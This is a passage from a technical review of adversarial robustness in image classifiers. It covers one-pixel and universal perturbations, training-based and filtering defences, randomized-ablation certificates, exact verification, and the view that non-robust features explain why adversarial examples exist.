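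A direct test would measure each image's distance to the decision boundary and check whether changing one pixel causes misclassification most often in the images closest to it. Su and colleagues do not report such a test.

### When the gradient mispredicts a pixel

A linear account of a real network uses the gradient as its weights. For a change v to one pixel's colours, it predicts that the margin will change by g·v, where g is the part of the gradient that belongs to that pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a limit on the error of this prediction. If colours run from 0 to 1 and Δm is the true change in the margin, then

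|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ 3λ/2.

λ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel changes colour. At a fraction t of the way from the old colour to the new one, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up the resulting errors along the path gives at most λ‖v‖²/2. The final limit follows because each of the three colour values can change by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most 3.

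The limit on the tangent plane's error grows with the square of the change. Making a change 255 times smaller makes its predicted effect 255 times smaller, but it divides the limit on the error by 255², or about 65,000. The possible error is therefore 255 times smaller relative to the prediction. This is why a tangent plane can describe faint perturbations well and still fail when one pixel changes from black to white.

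For a full change to a pixel, the formula guarantees a lower margin only if the predicted fall exceeds 1.5λ. If λ = 1 and the predicted fall is 0.5, the true result could be anything from a fall of 2 to a rise of 1. We can be sure which of two pixels lowers the margin more only if their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of their error limits.

The bound only says how large the error could be. The researchers do not estimate λ, and many networks break the bound's smoothness assumption because their gradients jump at the creases between flat pieces. They therefore also measured the errors directly. They ran a version of their search, stopped it before step 1,000, and tried every unchanged pixel in the colour the gradient recommended. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and the true changes in the margin:

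| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training | −0.09 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained on few-pixel attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 with ordinary training | −0.21 |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 |

"Robust" networks here are those trained to resist perturbations with a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Even at the highest correlation, 0.28, a linear fit accounts for only about 8% of the variation between pixels. The correlation was negative on both networks with ordinary training.

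The problem is clearest for the pixels with the largest predicted effects. On one robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would each lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020. On two of the robust CIFAR-10 networks, the top pixels did lower the margin, but by only about a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount. This weakens the case for uneven weights as a complete explanation, because some of the largest gradients do not correspond to large effects.

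The gradient was still somewhat useful for choosing a colour. The colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.

On all the networks, the effect of swapping one changed pixel for another was close to the sum of the effects of restoring the old pixel and changing the new one, with correlations between 0.95 and 1.00. So the linear prediction seems to fail mainly because a single pixel's effect isn't proportional to the size of its change, rather than because pixels interact. However, restoring the old pixel usually had a much larger effect than changing the new one, which would raise the correlation even if the new pixel's contribution were not quite additive.

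The researchers took these measurements after the search had already changed several pixels, 50 on ImageNet, and used only images on which it had not yet succeeded. By then, the search had probably used up many of the pixels for which the gradient was right. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, it accepted gradient-guided swaps 1.8 times as often as blind ones just before step 100, but no more often just before step 1,000. The gradient may therefore be a better guide at the start of an attack than the table suggests.

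The results are good evidence that large single-pixel changes have strongly nonlinear effects in these networks, but they do not show that nonlinearity makes one-pixel attacks easier. The top pixels usually did less damage than the gradient predicted, so nonlinearity often weakened the attack. An attack can still benefit from the exceptions, because it needs only one pixel with a large enough actual effect.

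### Why a few inputs can reach any class

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) ask how many input values an attacker must change to make a classifier output a chosen class, if each value can change by any amount.

The explanation starts with flat boundaries. Twenty hyperplanes can divide a high-dimensional space into 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, each on a particular side of every hyperplane. If one input changes by a large enough amount, the signs of its weights determine which side of each hyperplane the point ends up on, regardless of where it started. If the signs are random, changing one input is likely to reach a given cell only when there are more than a million inputs to choose from.

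An attacker who changes two inputs can also vary the ratio between the changes, so each pair can reach 40 cells, while a single input can reach only two, by moving up or down. With 250 inputs there are 31,125 pairs, which gives a total of over a million cells, counting overlaps. Many pairs reach the same cells, and in an experiment with this many inputs, the pairs covered only about 35% of the cells. Coverage rises quickly towards 100% as the number of inputs grows.

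For a deep piecewise-linear network with m classes, the argument uses a path through the scores:

1. Take the image x and any image y from the target class, and draw a straight line between them in image space.
2. Record the network's m scores along this line. They trace a path made of straight segments.
3. Return to x and choose any m input values. Keep all the others fixed.
4. On the current flat piece, calculate how to change the m chosen values so that the scores follow the recorded path.
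5. At each crease, repeat the calculation with the new piece's weights, until the scores equal those of y.

Step 4 works because there are as many adjustable inputs as scores. Suppose there are two classes, and changing the chosen inputs by a and b changes the scores by 2a + b and a − b. To change the scores by −1 and +4, the attacker solves two equations and gets a = 1 and b = −3. The route may cross thousands of creases, but the attacker keeps adjusting the same m values, so the ℓ0 norm never exceeds m. The ℓ2 norm has no such limit, because many small steps can add up to a large change.

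The method can get stuck at a crease if the weights on each side send it back to the other. Shamir and colleagues avoid this by allowing m + 1 inputs to change instead of m. The method might also take ever smaller steps towards a point short of the target, and they have not proved that this never happens. The argument also assumes that the equations in step 4 always have a solution, that the creases do not line up in special ways, and that the computer can use infinitely precise numbers.

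One test of the method used a small MNIST network with one hidden layer and an accuracy of 95.72%. With m = 10 classes, the test changed only the 11 pixels that varied most in the training images. These changes made the network give an image of a 7 the same scores as an image of any other digit. Many of the 1,000 runs failed to converge, and the test found no examples with ten pixels.

A colour pixel has three values and an MNIST pixel has only one, so by the same argument 4 pixels should be enough to reach any class on CIFAR-10, and 334 should be enough on a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. These counts are for targeted attacks, and changing the label to any wrong class takes fewer changes. In a linear classifier without limits on pixel values, changing one input is enough if its weights differ between classes. Raising it far enough produces the class with the largest weight on that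 input, and lowering it far enough produces the class with the smallest, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

Pixel values in real images must stay between 0 and 255, and this limit is the main obstacle to a one-pixel attack. The argument therefore explains why a few inputs can control all the scores, but not why a change of at most 255 levels is large enough. Shamir and colleagues contrast their result with a 2018 theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, which keeps every value within its range. That theorem guarantees only an untargeted change, and the number of inputs that must change grows with the square root of the total number of inputs. Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more inputs their own method would need under this limit.

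## Defences and guarantees

The most direct defence is adversarial training, or training a network on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple version when they introduced universal perturbations. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes over its training images, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. They scaled the perturbation for each of these images to the shortest length that changed the label, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% for the original network.

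A second round with ten new perturbations gave 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on the first. Errors on unaltered images also rose slightly. The network had presumably learned to resist the ten patterns it saw, while the algorithm could still find others.

### Training with one shared perturbation

Shafahi and colleagues let the perturbation change along with the network. They write training as a min-max problem:

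minimise over w the maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ ξ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + v).

Here w stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the gradient attack on the average loss from earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Other researchers had thought this too expensive, because they assumed that every change to the weights required a new universal perturbation built from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep v from one batch to the next and improve it a little each time:

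1. Add v to every image in the batch and change the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to v.
3. Move every entry of v by the full limit ξ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip v to the limit.

If v starts at zero and its limit is 8 levels, every entry is always −8, 0 or 8. The pattern can therefore change a lot between batches, which may stop the network from adapting to a single pattern.

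The method takes about twice as long as ordinary training because each batch needs two gradient computations. A faster variant computes the gradients for the weights and for v in the same backward pass, so it takes almost no longer than ordinary training.

The table shows results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels. The per-image attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 20 gradient-sign steps and clips the result to the limit after each one.

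| Training | Accuracy without attack | Universal attack | Per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per image, one gradient-sign step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per image, seven PGD steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, cheaper variant | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

Universal training lowered clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) by less than two points and made the universal attack largely ineffective. Per-image PGD training lowered clean accuracy by eight points and took about four times as much computation as universal training. It also protects against universal perturbations, because an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image could choose the same one for all of them. Universal training does not give the same protection against per-image perturbations, and the universally trained network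 kept only 17.2% accuracy under the per-image attack.

The second row shows that a weak test can be misleading. That network correctly classified 95.2% of images perturbed with a single gradient-sign step, the attack it had trained on, and did better on them than on unaltered images. An attack with twenty smaller steps reduced its accuracy to zero.

On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 10 levels, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The variant that needs less compute reached only 28.3% under attack. For ResNet-101, Shafahi and colleagues report a rise from 7.2% to 74.4%, but they do not give the retrained network's clean accuracy. They also tested their networks mainly with their own gradient attack. Two later attacks, SGA and DM-UAP, find stronger perturbations on ordinary networks, so the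 reported figures are upper limits on the retrained networks' accuracy under attack.

### Removing the perturbation before classification

A defender can also clean the image before classification, without changing the classifier. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) placed a small network, the rectifier, in front of a fixed classifier. They trained the rectifier so that the classifier gave a perturbed image the same label as the clean one.

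For each classifier, the researchers computed 50 universal perturbations with the original algorithm, 25 with an ℓ∞ limit and 25 with an ℓ2 limit. They used 20 of each type for training and 5 for testing. To get more training patterns, they added up random multiples of existing ones until they had 250 of each type.

A separate detector determines whether to use the rectifier's output, because cleaning an unperturbed image can lower accuracy by one or two points. The detector takes the difference between the image before and after cleaning, separates it into its component frequencies, and uses these to classify the image as clean or perturbed. On GoogLeNet, it was right 98.5% of the time for ℓ∞ perturbations when trained on the same type, and 81.3% when trained on ℓ2 perturbations.

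Akhtar and colleagues report a "defense rate" of 96.4% for GoogLeNet against ℓ∞ perturbations. This is the accuracy with the defence divided by the accuracy on clean images. But only half of the test images were perturbed, and their other figures imply that a classifier with no defence would score roughly 62%. On the perturbed images alone, the defence raised accuracy from about 25% to about 93% of its clean level.

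That is a large gain, but all the training and test perturbations came from the same algorithm. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which introduced the GD-UAP attack, tested the rectifier on GoogLeNet with a different kind of perturbation. The rectifier stopped the original perturbations but did very poorly against the new ones, and various simple image transformations worked better.

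The rectifier also depends on secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the rectifier can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. They expect the resulting perturbations to be stronger, but argue that their detector would catch them more easily. Shafahi and colleagues are more sceptical, citing work by Carlini and Wagner which shows that attackers who know about such a cleaning step can easily get around it, at least with per-image perturbations.

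### Filters and informed attackers

Simple filters need no training. A median filter replaces each colour value with the median of the nine values in the 3 × 3 block around it. Suppose these values are 100, 102, 103, 104, 105, 107, 108, 110 and 112, with 105 in the centre. Their median is 105. If a one-pixel attack raises the centre value to 255, the median becomes 107, so the filter removes almost all of the change.

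An attacker who knows about the filter can work around it by changing neighbouring pixels together, since five of the nine values are enough to set the median. If the attacker recolours a solid block of 4 × 5 pixels, the filter restores the four corners, where only four of the nine values are new, but leaves the other 16 pixels in the new colour. The filter still makes the attack harder, because the attacker can no longer scatter 20 pixels over the most sensitive positions. But the attacker hardly has to change the search, because differential evolution and Sparse-RS use only outputs and can treat the filter and the classifier as a single network.

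Colour reduction rounds each colour value in a pixel to one of a few levels. With three bits per colour there are eight levels, about 36 apart. Many few-pixel attacks set colour values only to 0 or 255, which are both among the eight levels, so rounding leaves the attacked pixels unchanged.

Colour reduction looks more promising against a universal perturbation of 10 levels, since rounding often removes a change that small. But if an image's values are spread evenly, the perturbation would keep much of its average effect in a network that responds almost linearly. A change of 10 pushes about 27% of the values to the next remaining level, and each of these changes by 36, so the average change is still 10.

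Rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which can make a gradient attack fail without making the network any safer. The attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, or search without gradients.

Morshed and colleagues list restoring pixels, detecting anomalies, transforming the input and robust training as the main defences against one-pixel attacks. The first three alter or inspect the image before the classifier sees it, so a convincing test must let the attacker search for perturbations with the defence in place. In Jetley and colleagues' resizing experiment, making the perturbations stronger undid most of the protection.

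### Training against a few changed pixels

Training a network to resist faint perturbations gives some protection against few-pixel attacks, but that protection weakens quickly as the attack changes more pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the GRS attack on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Five had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and four against ℓ2. With 20 changed pixels, GRS reduced their robust accuracy to between 3.1% and 11.8%. Two other networks, sAT and sTRADES, had been trained on few-pixel attacks and kept 34.8% and 58.0%.

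The table gives robust accuracy at several pixel budgets for an ordinary network, one network of each RobustBench type, and sAT:

| Training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Against ℓ∞ perturbations | 45.2% | 22.5% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Against ℓ2 perturbations | 59.6% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Against few-pixel attacks (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 19.7% |

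The figures for the three robust networks at 5, 10 and 30 pixels come from running an earlier version of GRS on 1,000 images, but the two versions were about equally strong on CIFAR-10.

Training against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations helped a great deal against attacks that changed five pixels, even though those networks had never trained on large changes to single pixels. Against 20-pixel attacks, little of the benefit was left. This is unsurprising, because 20-pixel attacks can make much larger changes than those used in training. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 commonly uses perturbations of length up to 0.5, while changing all three colour channels of 20 pixels by their full range gives a perturbation of length √60, about 7.7.

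Zhong and Liu developed the training method for sAT and sTRADES. For every batch of training images, the program runs 20 steps of sparse-PGD and trains the network on the result. sAT minimises the loss on the perturbed images. sTRADES minimises the loss on the clean images plus a penalty for any difference between predictions on the clean and perturbed versions. This usually reduces clean accuracy less than sAT does. The attack used in training changes 120 pixels, six times as many as the test allows. Changing more pixels probably makes up for the small number of steps, in which the attack often misses the best pixels.

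The attack results also put an upper limit on how much this training reduces clean accuracy. A network's clean accuracy can't be lower than its accuracy under attack, which was 80.4% for sAT and 85.8% for sTRADES under the weakest attack on each. An ordinary network of similar design had a clean accuracy of 93.9%, so the reduction is at most about 14 percentage points for sAT and 8 for sTRADES.

The gap between weak and strong attacks is especially wide on these two networks:

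| Attack, 20 pixels | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, better variant | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |

Testing sAT only with sparse-PGD, the attack it trained on, would make it look more than twice as robust as it is. Training against this attack seems to have made the gradient misleading rather than just weak, since the pixels it predicted would work best tended to be worse than average. Sparse-RS and GRS suffer less from this because they reject steps that don't help. Even the GRS figures overstate robustness. Counting an image as broken when either GRS or the ensemble succeeds leaves 31.9% for sAT, and a longer run of the earlier GRS leaves 55.3% for sTRADES.

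### Why shorter training fails

Training with twenty attack steps per batch is slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Robust accuracy under the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble with 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The one-step sAT networks had learned to handle only one-step attacks. One of them, trained with a budget of 20 pixels, correctly classified 77.5% of clean images but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, apparently because the altered pixels had become a clue to the right answer. Training with larger budgets did not help, and it reduced clean accuracy to 70.2% with 40 pixels and 32.5% with 120.

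Similar failures occur in one-step training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, usually because the steps are the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by scaling the one-step perturbations down. The accuracy of the network trained with 20 pixels never fell below 69%, so it was not failing against weaker perturbations of the same pixels. The perturbations that broke the network changed mostly different pixels, so methods that correct the step size do little here.

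Few-pixel training is also less stable. After a tiny change to the weights, an entirely different set of pixels may be the most harmful, so the training images can change abruptly. On the 0–1 scale, two perturbations that each change 120 pixels can be up to √720 ≈ 27 apart. The maximum distance is about 3.5 under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels and 1 under the usual ℓ2 limit.

Zhong and colleagues proved that a larger distance allows larger jumps in the gradient used for training. Their remedy combines a loss like sTRADES's with soft labels, which give the correct class a probability below 1 and spread the rest over the other classes. They report that this prevents the failure and closes much of the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

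### Robust networks on ImageNet

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested four ImageNet networks that had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. None of the ImageNet networks in the comparison had trained on few-pixel attacks. The table gives robust accuracy under GRS:

| Network | Training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
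| ResNet-18 (Salman) | ℓ∞ | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | ℓ∞ | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | ℓ∞ | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

ℓ∞ training made little difference for the three ResNets. They also start with lower accuracy, because ℓ∞ training reduces accuracy on clean images. XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, did much better. Its architecture may not explain this, since a network of the same type trained on CIFAR-10 kept only 8.5% at 20 pixels, within the range of the other robust networks. The networks also differ in more than architecture, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

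### Certificates from random subsets of pixels

Every robust accuracy above is only an upper bound. A certificate is a proof, so it gives a lower bound. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain one by letting the classifier see only a few pixels at a time:

1. Choose s of the image's N pixels at random and hide all the others.
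2. Run a network that has trained on such images, and count its answer as a vote.
3. Repeat this with many random subsets, and return the class with the most votes.

An attacker who changes k pixels can affect a vote only if the subset used for that vote contains at least one of them. A random subset of s of the image's N pixels misses a single changed pixel with probability 1 − s/N. If a CIFAR-10 classifier sees 64 of the 1,024 pixels, this is 1 − 64/1,024 = 93.75%. The attacker can therefore influence at most 6.25% of the votes, whichever pixel they change and whatever colour they make it.

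For k changed pixels, the chance that a subset misses all of them is a product of k factors:

(N − s)/N × (N − s − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − s − k + 1)/(N − k + 1).

| Changed pixels | Subsets that miss all of them | Votes the attacker can influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 27.6% |
| 6 | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| 11 | 49.0% | 51.0% |

Suppose 80% of the subsets vote for "ship". Changing five pixels can take away at most 27.6 percentage points, so "ship" keeps at least 52.4% and still wins. With six pixels it might keep only 47.8%, which no longer guarantees a majority, so the certificate for this image is five pixels. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most ten pixels.

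There are too many subsets to test, so the program estimates the vote from a random sample. If 8,000 of 10,000 sampled subsets vote for "ship", then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true share is at least 78.1% with 99.9% confidence. That is still just enough to guarantee the classification against changes to five pixels, with at most a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong.

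Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, so at least half of the test images have a guarantee of that size or larger. A method published at about the same time, which adds random noise instead of hiding pixels, had medians of 4 and 1. One likely reason is that hidden pixels are marked in the network's input and noisy ones are not.

By the same formula, certifying an MNIST image against 8 changed pixels requires basing each vote on at most 64 of its 784 pixels. For 16 changed pixels in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the limit is about 2,100 of 50,176, or 4%. Using more pixels would make each vote more accurate but let the attacker influence more votes.

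On MNIST, accuracy fell by only about 2.3%. When Levine and Feizi attacked their classifier, they had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. The true median number of pixels needed must be between the certified 8 and the 31 found by the attack, so the certificate may considerably understate the classifier's robustness.

### Exact verification

Random ablation certifies a new classifier that decides by voting. Exact verification instead works on an existing network. For a given image, it either proves that no change to k pixels alters the label or finds a change that does.

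For a fixed set of pixels, the allowed colours form a box, and existing verifiers for ℓ∞ perturbations can handle boxes. They calculate upper and lower limits for every neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where b is 0.5 and a ranges from 0 to 1, its output lies between 0 and 1.5. If the final lower limit on the margin is positive, the label can't change. Otherwise, the limits may be too loose, because they ignore that many neurons depend on the same inputs. An exact verifier then splits the box into smaller cases until it has an answer.

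Proving that no change to a single pixel can alter the label of a CIFAR-10 image takes only 1,024 checks, one per pixel, but there are trillions of possible sets of five pixels. Shapira and colleagues, who published few-pixel verifiers in 2023 and 2024, reduce the number of checks by testing larger sets that each cover many small ones. If no change to a set of 32 pixels can alter the label, no change to any two of those pixels can either.

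One simple covering divides the 1,024 pixels into 64 groups of 16. Any two pixels lie within some pair of groups, so checking all 2,016 pairs of groups covers all 523,776 pairs of pixels. If a 32-pixel set fails, the verifier has to check smaller sets within it, because the network may be vulnerable to changing all 32 pixels but not to changing any two.

Verification becomes harder as the pixel budget grows. To cover every set of five pixels with the same groups, the verifier would need about 7.6 million sets of 80 pixels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network rarely withstands even ten changed pixels, so nearly all of these sets would fail verification and need splitting. No proof would be possible for about 94% of test images, because the network either misclassifies them already or fails when GRS changes five pixels.

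### Certificates against universal perturbations

Per-image certificates also limit universal perturbations. If a network has certificates for 70% of images at a given ℓ∞ limit, no single perturbation within that limit can change the labels of more than 30%. A universal certificate is a weaker requirement, because it can hold even if every image is vulnerable to some perturbation, as long as no single perturbation works on too many of them.

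Per-image certificates can greatly understate a classifier's robustness to universal perturbations. For example, a linear classifier may have two equally common classes, with every image close enough to the boundary for an allowed perturbation to push it across. Per-image certificates then cover 0% of the images. But a universal perturbation can push only one of the two classes across, so it causes at most half of the images to be misclassified.

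A verifier can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy under any universal perturbation by examining images in batches. For each batch, it finds the lowest accuracy that any single perturbation could cause. The bound is the average of these worst cases over random batches. It holds because a universal perturbation must be the same for every batch, while the worst cases can each use a different one.

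With n = 1, the bound is the ordinary per-image certificate, which gives 0% for the linear classifier. With two images per batch, half of the batches contain one image of each class, and one of those two images is still classified correctly, so the bound rises to 25%. It reaches about 38% with ten images and 46% with a hundred, approaching the true value of 50%.

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues published work on certifying networks against universal perturbations, and the CITRUS method trains networks for such certification. The calculation is much harder for deep networks than in the linear example, because the verifier must track how the same perturbation affects every image in the batch at once. If it treats the images separately, it obtains only the weaker per-image bound.

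## How the results changed the study of robustness

Research on adversarial examples was growing quickly when one-pixel attacks and universal perturbations appeared, so later work that resembles them often came from other sources. The influence of the two attacks is easiest to trace in four areas: explanations of why adversarial examples exist, the choice of what an attacker may change, attacks on scenes viewed through a camera, and attacks on models that combine images with text.

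### Features that predict the label

Researchers had explained universal perturbations by the shape of decision boundaries, but they had not explained why training produces that shape. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that this happens because the faint patterns that fool a network often also help it classify ordinary images.

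*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker adds to each image the perturbation r, within a size limit, that makes y·f(x + r) as low as possible.

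A feature can be very useful without being robust. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is on average 1 level above mid-grey in one class and 1 level below it in the other, and the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels. A single value predicts the class correctly only 52% of the time. The average of all the values is right 99.7% of the time, because most of the variation cancels. But lowering every value by 2 levels moves the average of a typical first-class image from 1 level above mid-grey to 1 level below, and the prediction is then wrong for 99.7% of images in that class.

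Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real adversarial perturbations contain useful features by training networks on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a training image and pick a target class at random.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network assign the image to the target class.
3. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

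In the new training set, a person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labeled "ship". If perturbations were only accidents of one network, the new network should learn nothing from them about real ships.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

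Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the perturbation might also make the image look very slightly more like the target class to a person. The last row guards against this by using fixed targets. Every dog might get the label "cat", for example, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and lose test accuracy. The network still reached 43.7%, which is strong evidence that the perturbations contain features that help classify ordinary images.

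A reverse experiment removed the non-robust features from the training images. The researchers started from unrelated images and changed them until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original training images. A network trained on the new images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

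This account also explains transfer, since networks that learn from the same data are likely to pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have causes other than the one in their account, which does not fit all adversarial examples. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

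Work on universal perturbations anticipated this idea but did not lead directly to it. A year earlier, Jetley and colleagues had used these perturbations to argue that networks classify images using the same input directions that make them vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues cite that paper, but they based their framework on work by Tsipras and others on the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their experiments used a separate perturbation for each image and did not use the one-pixel attack.

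### What a universal perturbation contains

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave VGG-19 an image, a universal perturbation and the sum of the two as separate inputs, and recorded all 1,000 class scores for each. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum followed those for the image and those for the perturbation, using the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

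To check the method, the researchers added pairs of ordinary photographs together. For 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

When a universal perturbation targeting the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the classifier's scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the image alone. Random noise changed the scores much less. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or about 26 levels, the scores for the clean and noisy images had a correlation of 0.91. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the universal perturbation supplies the features and the image acts like noise.

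The effect was weaker for an untargeted universal perturbation and reversed for a perturbation made for one image, where the scores still mostly followed the image even though the top label had changed. The plots in the main paper all use the same photograph, and a supplement covers other images and networks.

If images only act as noise, an attacker's choice of photographs for computing the perturbation should matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried three other photo collections in place of ImageNet. Targeted perturbations computed from one of them, VOC, fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of ImageNet images on average and produced the intended label on 74.7%. With Places365, a collection of scenes, the figures were 92.1% and 73.4%. Using ImageNet itself was only marginally better.

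Perturbations computed on plain white images or Gaussian noise were less effective than those computed on photographs. The images therefore matter, and calling them "noise" is an overstatement. Computing an effective perturbation seems to require images with the kinds of structure found in photographs, even if the objects in them do not matter.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with universal perturbations. They used ResNet-18 networks and ten broad classes built from ImageNet, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus". They selected images on which the universal perturbation had produced the target label, and trained new networks on the perturbed images with that label. These networks reached at most 23.2% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 74.5% for networks trained on images that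 had each been perturbed separately. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 23.3% and 64.3%.

Accuracy fell as more images shared a perturbation:

| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Park and colleagues tested whether networks trained on perturbations made for pairs of images did worse because the two images have to share a fixed amount of perturbation. They halved the length of the perturbations made for single images. Networks trained on these still reached 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for pairs, so sharing the length does not explain the loss. Another possible reason is that a new network memorises a few repeated patterns instead of learning features from them, but using more distinct universal perturbations helped only slightly.

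Visible features might account for an accuracy as low as 23.2%, since a network with random, fixed internal features can exceed 30% on the same classes with normal training. As a control, the researchers made a version with ℓ∞ perturbations in which the visible features pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 26.5% with random targets and 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations therefore carry some useful non-robust signal, but much less than perturbations for single images.

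Universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen label make more sense to a person than perturbations made for a single image. The perturbation for "bird", for example, contains shapes like birds' heads when magnified. In one study, researchers cut out 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels and tested each one alone. The squares that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target class, though the researchers judged the resemblance themselves and did not test it with independent viewers.

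Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted by more than eight pixels, whereas perturbations made for single images then produced the target label no more often than chance. Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a perturbation that works on most photographs should also work on shifted ones. Shifting the perturbation instead should have about the same effect if the network treats a shifted image much like the original.

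Park and colleagues also found that repeated searches for the same target class gave perturbations that looked alike, even when they added a penalty for similarity. This agrees with what Mopuri and colleagues had reported for the original algorithm.

### Whether features and boundaries conflict

For a linear classifier, features and boundaries are two descriptions of the same thing. In the CIFAR-10 example above, the feature is the average of all the values, and the boundary is the flat surface where that average equals mid-grey. The shortest perturbation that takes a typical image to the boundary changes every value by 1 level, for an ℓ2 length of about 55 units.

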